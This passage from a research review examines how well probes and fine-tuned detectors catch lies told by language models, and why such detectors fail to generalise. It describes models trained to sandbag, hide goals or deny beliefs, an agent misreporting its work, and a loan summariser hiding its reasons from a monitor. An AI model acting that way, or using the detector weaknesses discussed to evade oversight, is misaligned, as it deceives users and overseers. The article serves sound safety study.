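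These averages are almost the same as in the earlier worked example, where a probe trained on one domain had an AUROC of 1.00 on that domain and 0.67 on a new one. In that example, the model had a shared direction, but the domain's own direction was three times as strong. The lies in Liars' Bench could share a weak direction in the same way. But a uniformly shared direction alone would not give 0.81 on one kind of lie and 0.49 on another, so some domain-specific directions or confounders must also raise or lower the scores.

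Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, found a similar gap without using probes. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings, including sycophancy, sandbagging and false explanations of the model's reasoning. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to detect whether a transcript contained a lie, using half of the kinds of lie for training and the other half for testing. The AUROC on the kinds used in training rose from 0.60 to 0.95, but on the others it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, and combining datasets did not improve it.

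Similar wording between two settings predicted whether a detector would transfer better than a shared category of lie did. Training on cases where a model denied being able to draw pictures with text characters helped a detector spot a model pretending to be bad at chess, since both involve a claimed lack of ability. Training on factual lies did not help a detector spot lies in role-play. A detector that learns the form of each setting can score well on every kind of lie in its training data, even if the model's internal representations of those lies have nothing in common.

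The results on pooling therefore conflict. Al Zami and colleagues found that probes trained on five datasets of lies transferred much better on Llama than probes trained on one. Their datasets included lies with several different causes, while the categories in DolusChat differ mainly in how a lie distorts the truth. But this difference cannot explain why pooling failed in Hopkins and colleagues' experiments.

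### Training on text the model did not write

One possible reason for poor transfer is that the training text did not come from the tested model. When researchers attribute a falsehood to a model that did not write it, the model's activations may reflect that the text is unlikely or out of character, and a probe can learn to detect that instead of the lie. Kirch and colleagues (2026) tested probes for eight kinds of behaviour and found that they generalised worse when trained on text the model had not produced. When the subject matter changed, AUROC fell most for the deception probes.

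Training detectors on a model's own lies is not enough to make them reliable on new kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues trained each detector on lies from the model they tested, and Hopkins and colleagues trained mainly on lies from open-weight models, yet both found large drops in performance on kinds of lie that were not in the training data.

Off-policy training also doesn't always lead to failure. The strongest evidence for transfer comes from *Telling FIBS*, which trained probes on 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. For most of the tested models, every transcript was off-policy. Nearly all the falsehoods contradicted either a well-known fact or one stated earlier in the transcript, so a reader could identify them from the text. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues then tested the probes on lies that the transcript alone does not reveal.

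One test used multiple-choice questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten, and added a hint that pointed to a different answer. If the model followed the hint, its answer counted as a lie. The most flexible probe was nearly perfect at detecting these lies in Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters. Another test used false answers that models developed in China give to politically sensitive questions. There, all four types of probe, including one that averages linear probes from several layers, had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest.

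A third test used eight models fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The probe's AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of them, 0.81 and 0.83 for two that concealed a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that concealed deliberate mistakes in maths. The probe also separated the activations of two models that gave the same denial, which was true for one and false for the other. The AUROC for that comparison was 0.995, and the wording of the denial cannot explain it because both models used the same words.

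The method may explain much of this success. The researchers usually add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" after the response and compare the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". This turns lies about politics, exams and hidden goals into the same kind of statement, a false answer about the model's previous response. A probe can then succeed with a direction that works for that kind of statement, even if it doesn't work for all lies. A fixed request at the end of a conversation had a similar benefit in Ichmoukhamedov and Martens's experiments.

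For the eight models with hidden goals, the most flexible probe detected lies no better than asking the model and comparing the probability that it would admit the lie with the probability that it would deny it. The median AUROC was 0.908 for the probe and 0.913 for this comparison. When agents pursued a secret side task, however, the best probes caught more of the harmful steps than the comparison did at a 1% false-alarm rate.

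### Prompted, pressured and trained-in lies

Even when a model writes a lie itself, it may do so only because a researcher arranged it. In the convincing game, researchers prompt the model to create a false impression. In the harm-pressure sets, they chose a threat that would make a lie likely. The FIBS dataset uses games, instructions and disreputable personas to elicit deception because models seldom deceive spontaneously.

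How a model came to lie can affect detection as much as what it lies about. Cooney compared lies that models told because of a prompt with lies they learned through fine-tuning, such as denying that they know the user's gender. The table gives median scores for two probes, one trained with Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method and one that reads the answer to "Did you lie?".

| Probe | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained-in lies | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained-in lies |
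|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest or deceptive instructions | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Both probes still ranked trained-in lies fairly well, but the first was almost useless at its fixed threshold. Fine-tuning was not the only cause, because the first probe's balanced accuracy was 0.50 when Cooney used a prompt instead of fine-tuning to make a model conceal the user's gender. The "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.85 on the prompted version, so its lower score on the fine-tuned models seems to come from the fine-tuning.

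Results can also differ between models trained to do the same thing. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team secretly trained models to underperform and another tried to identify them. Deception probes gave clearly raised scores on a model called Cedar across many evaluations, even after the investigators controlled for whether its answers were correct. A second model, Oak, scored no higher when it underperformed than when a password restored its full ability. The first team also trained models to show harmless, distracting behaviours, which set off false alarms that the investigators found hard to correct for.

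Researchers had the least influence on the political falsehoods, which came from the developers' training, and on the false reports in AgentDecept, where most tasks contained no request to mislead the user. Neither set shows a model lying to protect a goal of its own. A model that repeats an official position may have learned it as the expected reply, and an agent that reports unfinished work as done may be careless. Liars' Bench and the datasets from Hopkins and colleagues contain many more lies, but researchers designed the prompts, threats or fine-tuning that motivated them.

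## Whether a detector can be validated for strategic lies

A detector's score on a test set predicts its performance in use only if the lies in the test resemble those it will be used to detect. This may not hold for strategic lies, which a model tells to achieve a goal. Researchers choose test lies by different criteria than such a model would, and they often cannot be sure that an example labelled as a lie is one.

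### How researchers and models choose lies

Researchers need to know which examples are lies, so they prefer claims that are clearly true or false and that the model has been shown to judge correctly. In Goyal and colleagues' training data, a reply counts as a lie only if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. Yet people most need a lie detector for statements they cannot check themselves, such as Levinstein and Herrmann's example that a $15 minimum wage would raise unemployment.

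A model that lies for a purpose would choose lies that serve that purpose. For example, an AI sales agent hiding a product's fault would need a claim that the customer will believe, that fits the conversation, and that makes the sale more likely. Such lies would differ from curated falsehoods like "Paris is in Egypt", even if the model had no information about the detector.

A hypothetical case shows how much this can matter. Suppose a detector catches 95% of lies that break an instruction but only 20% of lies that follow one, as might happen with a probe that partly tracks compliance. If 90% of the lies in the test break an instruction, the detector catches

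0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20% = 87.5%

of them. If only 20% of the lies in actual use break an instruction, it catches

0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 20% = 35%.

Adding more lies to the test in the same proportions would only make the 87.5% estimate more precise. Reporting the two rates separately would help, because anyone who could estimate the mix of lies in actual use could then reweight them. But a test with 100 lies would contain only ten that follow an instruction, and catching two of those ten is consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 56%. Even if the 95% were exact, the share of lies caught in use could be anywhere from 21% to 63%. Reweighting also can't correct for kinds of lies that are missing from the test.

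The mix of lies would not matter if the detector caught every kind equally well, which a probe might do if it had found a strong shared direction.

### Why the labels are uncertain

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have examples of strategic lies that they can confidently label, which they would need to test a detector. The paper defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to achieve some outcome. To apply that label, a researcher has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

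Some behaviour that looks strategic may be a reflex. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs to make an opponent believe something false. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably more like the opossum. A model trained to summarise loan applications is harder to classify. It was rewarded for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which may have been a way to hide its reasons or just a habit.

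Smith and colleagues suggest distinguishing strategic lies from learned routines by changing the situation. If a dog whines to be let out when it only wants to play, and keeps whining when its owner clearly doesn't believe it, it has probably learned a routine and isn't reasoning about what the owner thinks. Researchers can vary a model's prompt in the same way, but they have to investigate each behaviour separately.

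Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is lying strategically. One prompt in MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described the agent's rigid posture and steady gaze between the lines of dialogue, as a novelist would. MASK's method labels the reply dishonest, though the model may not have been trying to mislead anyone. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to have written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher or AI engineer, which it seldom did for prompts from real users. They concede that the question may have made the model notice that the scenario was artificial.

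A prompt may also change what the model believes. In an experiment inspired by the convincing game in Liars' Bench, Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini usually kept to this identity even after they said "You can stop roleplaying now", a phrase that nearly always ended the roles in MASK. They suggest that Gemini had come to believe it was Qwen, in which case its statements were mistaken but honest. This would undermine the convincing game.

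The evidence for a change of belief is not strong, because Gemini may have just been following its system prompt. Smith and colleagues reject this explanation because Gemini readily dropped the identity when the prompt told it to "pretend" to be Qwen. But a request to stop role-playing applies more obviously to a model that was told to pretend than to one that was told it is Qwen.

Hopkins and colleagues' labels show that these problems are common in practice. They first labelled a response by comparing it with the model's answer to a neutral question, then had GPT-5 review the label with full information about the case. The review changed about 25% of the labels, and 46% in one of the sycophancy settings. In another setting, a star marked the correct options in the examples shown to the model, then marked a wrong option in the real question. Models often chose the starred option and justified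 it without mentioning the star. Hopkins and colleagues labelled this a lie, but they acknowledge that the process that writes the explanation may have no access to the cause of the choice. If it has no access, the explanation is not a lie, and a detector that correctly classified it as honest would be marked wrong.

### Five ways around the problem

One option is to ignore intent and detect any statement the model knows to be false, as Liars' Bench does. Such statements are easier to elicit than strategic lies. But this kind of detector could miss some strategic deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some open models reliably deceive without saying anything false. This weakens Smith and colleagues' argument that a detector of known falsehoods would catch strategic deception because deceiving requires the ability to say something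 one knows to be false. To label statements, researchers also still have to know what the model believes, whether a prompt has changed that belief, and whether a line spoken in character counts as false.

Another source of labels is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. If a model writes that it intends to deceive the user, its answer can clearly be labelled deceptive, and Smith and colleagues consider such labels sound for current models. But labelling everything else as honest would misclassify any deception that the model did not write about. Researchers also could not tell whether a detector validated on these labels had detected deception or only the written intention, which a reader could find without a probe.

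Fine-tuning a model to lie gives researchers more control, but it changes the model's behavior, possibly without changing its beliefs. They can try to implant a belief by training the model on many synthetic documents that treat a fictional claim as fact. This sometimes works, though less well for implausible claims, and they have to check whether it worked with the same methods they would use for any other belief. If they then train the model to conceal the belief, they remove much of the evidence that the model holds it.

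Researchers could instead look for deception in realistic tasks, especially those where a model acts as well as talks. If an agent deletes a file, works around its absence, and then tells the user that the file is still there, its actions are evidence that it doesn't believe what it said. Smith and colleagues are optimistic about studying such cases, but natural behaviour tends to have more possible explanations than behaviour in a designed experiment. In 2025 they also thought it quite possible that models did not yet deceive strategically in natural settings.

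The remaining option is to train detectors on simple lies and hope that they generalise. Smith and colleagues write that "our objection is not that such generalisation will definitely fail". But developers lack a way to show that it has succeeded. They would need that evidence before taking a costly step, such as pausing a deployment, in response to a detector's findings.

Smith and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't require labels for individual lies. Two equally capable models play a game in which lying sometimes helps a player win, and only one of them has a lie detector. Without the detector, each should win half the time, so if the model with the detector wins more often, the detector has provided useful information. The test also partly addresses the selection argument, because the players choose lies that seem plausible and likely to help them win. However, in a game such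 as werewolf, where certain roles usually have to lie, a detector could help by identifying a player's role rather than detecting lies. Lies that win games may also differ from lies a model tells about its own conduct.

### Liars whose beliefs researchers checked

Cooney tried to solve the labelling problem for models trained to lie. A survey of seven families of such models found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to deny. One family was trained to underperform on tests, and its developers wrote that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". An earlier model was supposed to believe its user was female, but it treated the user as male in 23% of Cooney's tests.

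The answer keys can be wrong too. Cooney used a model without the usual safety refusals to check Llama's answers to the hazardous multiple-choice questions in Liars' Bench. Its judgments differed from the key for 13% of the answers labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. Some of these differences may be the checking model's own errors, but bad labels could partly explain a detector's low score on this dataset.

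Cooney then built 13 models from two versions of Qwen, using seven hidden behaviours. Some of the models "knew" the user's gender and denied it, some made deliberate mistakes in maths, and others fabricated citations or dodged requests that might harm animals. The procedure was as follows:

1. Write a system prompt that describes the hidden behaviour and tells the model to deny it.
2. Generate about 2,000 questions, some of which call for the behaviour.
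3. Record the original model's reasoning and answers under this prompt, and have another model make small corrections.
4. Remove the prompt and fine-tune the model on the corrected records.

The resulting models mention the hidden behaviour in their reasoning but deny it in their answers. For example, one model reasoned that the user was a woman and translated "I went to the bakery" into French with the feminine *allée*. When the user asked directly, the model reasoned that it knew the user's gender but replied that it had no information about it. Cooney kept only responses whose reasoning showed what the model believed.

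Because the training data included this reasoning, the models could have learned to recite it. Cooney therefore gave them new tasks in which the belief was relevant but the question did not mention it. The gender models acted on the intended belief in 60% of cases with one version of Qwen and 78% with the other. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. This is good evidence that the beliefs extend beyond the training examples, though a model could still have learned a broad habit rather than a belief.

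On these models' trained-in lies, the two activation probes had median balanced accuracies of 0.52 and 0.65, as reported earlier. A classifier that used the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions scored 0.85 on prompted lies but only 0.50, which is chance, on trained-in lies. The best detector was GPT-5.5 Pro, a judge that read each model's reasoning as well as its answer and reached 0.82. This comparison favours the judge because Cooney had selected lies whose reasoning revealed the model's belief, so it does not show how well a judge would do if the reasoning did not reveal it.

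This selection is hard to avoid. To prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers need a method that already exposes the lie. A test set of verified lies therefore contains only lies that at least one method can detect, and those may be the easier ones to catch. Still, verification makes the probes' failure more informative, because bad labels are less likely to explain it than to explain a low score on the earlier models.

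Lies were easier to detect in more capable models, at least when a prompt told the models to lie. Cooney tested 31 models, ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, on trivia questions, using 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. For each of the four detectors, the rank correlation between a model's score on a capability index and the detector's accuracy was between 0.41 and 0.71.

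Scores varied a lot around this trend. The "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.93 on Qwen 3.5 27B but 0.73 on Kimi K2.6, the most capable model in the set. The judge's four lowest scores, from 0.52 to 0.60, came from older models that do not write out their reasoning before answering, so its trend partly reflects whether there was any reasoning to read. Cooney did not measure a trend for trained-in lies.

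### Whether a model has beliefs to contradict

All these tests assume that a model has beliefs. Sceptics argue that a language model only predicts which words come next, so nothing inside it needs to be sensitive to truth. Levinstein and Herrmann think this confuses a system's goal with the means it uses to reach it. An investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about companies to make one. Representing what is true may likewise help a model predict text, so they regard the existence of beliefs as largely an empirical question. Goldstein and Levinstein, writing in *Philosophy of AI*, also reject the objection that memorisation and shallow shortcuts fully explain what models do.

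Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, inferred a degree of belief from a model's outputs and tested whether this one number could be used to predict the model's responses to new prompts. They conclude that it is useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs. Smith and colleagues use a similar standard, by which a system has a belief to the extent that attributing that belief to it helps predict what it does.

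Predicting behaviour from beliefs usually requires also knowing what the system wants. We can infer what an animal believes because we are fairly sure it wants food and safety. With a language model, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain, so several combinations may fit the same behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein add that standard ways of getting people to report their beliefs honestly, such as paying them for accurate forecasts, don't work on a system that cannot be paid. They recommend looking for beliefs in the model's activations instead.

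A probe can succeed without finding a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by predicting the opposite of whatever his uncle says, because the uncle is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate, but the forecaster does not believe them or use them when he buys shares. Similarly, a probe can be accurate because of information that the model does not use. Such a probe may still work as a lie detector, but it could fail on a new kind of lie if the relation between the activations and the truth changes, just as the forecaster's method fails once the uncle starts to get things right.

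A model that tracked truth differently in each domain would also have beliefs in some sense, even without a single truth direction. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, because its purpose is to make a representation useful to the people who measure it. Better methods might also find a uniform scheme that a linear probe at one layer misses, for instance if the model computed the truth of compound statements at later layers than that of simple ones.

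Deception could lack a common internal marker too. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of another's line of fire. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, even though the program may find each one by a separate search and have no internal representation of a discovered attack. If a model's strategic lies arose in this way, there would be no reason to expect a probe trained on some of them to detect the others. The main argument for optimism, made by the AI developer Anthropic in 2024, is that it may be very hard for a model to act deceptively without "thinking" about deception. This is plausible for elaborate plans but less so for habits. Neither argument establishes what happens in current models.

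### Using a detector as one signal among several

Cooney distinguishes a strong hope for lie detectors from a weak one. The strong hope is that a detector could support a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a certain goal". The weak hope is that it could add useful evidence to an audit, even if it partly detects general misbehaviour instead of lying. Cooney considers the strong hope far beyond current methods and the weak hope plausible.

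The hypothetical detector from the selection argument shows how different these standards are. Suppose it flags 5% of honest denials, and an auditor thinks a model's denial has a 20% chance of being a lie. The table gives the chance that the denial is a lie after the auditor sees the detector's result.

| Share of lies caught | Chance of a lie if flagged | Chance of a lie if not flagged |
|---|---|---|
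| 87.5%, as in the test | 81% | 3% |
| 35%, as in use | 64% | 15% |

An auditor who trusted the test would put the chance that an unflagged denial is a lie at only 3%, low enough for the strong hope. The correct figure is 15%, only slightly below the starting point. A flag is still informative in both cases, so an imperfect detector is more useful for deciding what to investigate than for clearing a model. How informative a flag is depends on the false-alarm rate, which can also differ between the test and actual use. If the detector that catches 35% of lies also flagged 20% of honest denials, a flag would raise the chance of a lie to only 30%.

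A second check helps most if it catches lies that the first one misses. Suppose a detector misses 65% of lies, and an auditor also compares the model's statements with a record of its actions, a comparison that alone catches half the lies. If the two methods miss lies independently, together they miss 32.5%. If the record exposes every lie that the detector catches, they miss 50%, and the detector adds nothing. A record of actions and a probe at least use different kinds of evidence, whereas two probes trained on the same curated statements are likely to miss the same lies.

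Some developers of detectors already recommend this limited role. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) advises auditors to use its method as one signal alongside other checks. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* uses a detector to send suspicious responses for further review while people label training data. Mistakes do less harm here, since a false alarm leads to some extra checking and other safeguards can still catch a missed lie, provided that nobody relaxes them because of the detector.

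Training a model to avoid a detector's flags is riskier. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that training with a lie detector reduced deception under certain conditions, including that the detector caught a high share of lies. Researchers do not yet have the labelled examples needed to measure that share for strategic lies.
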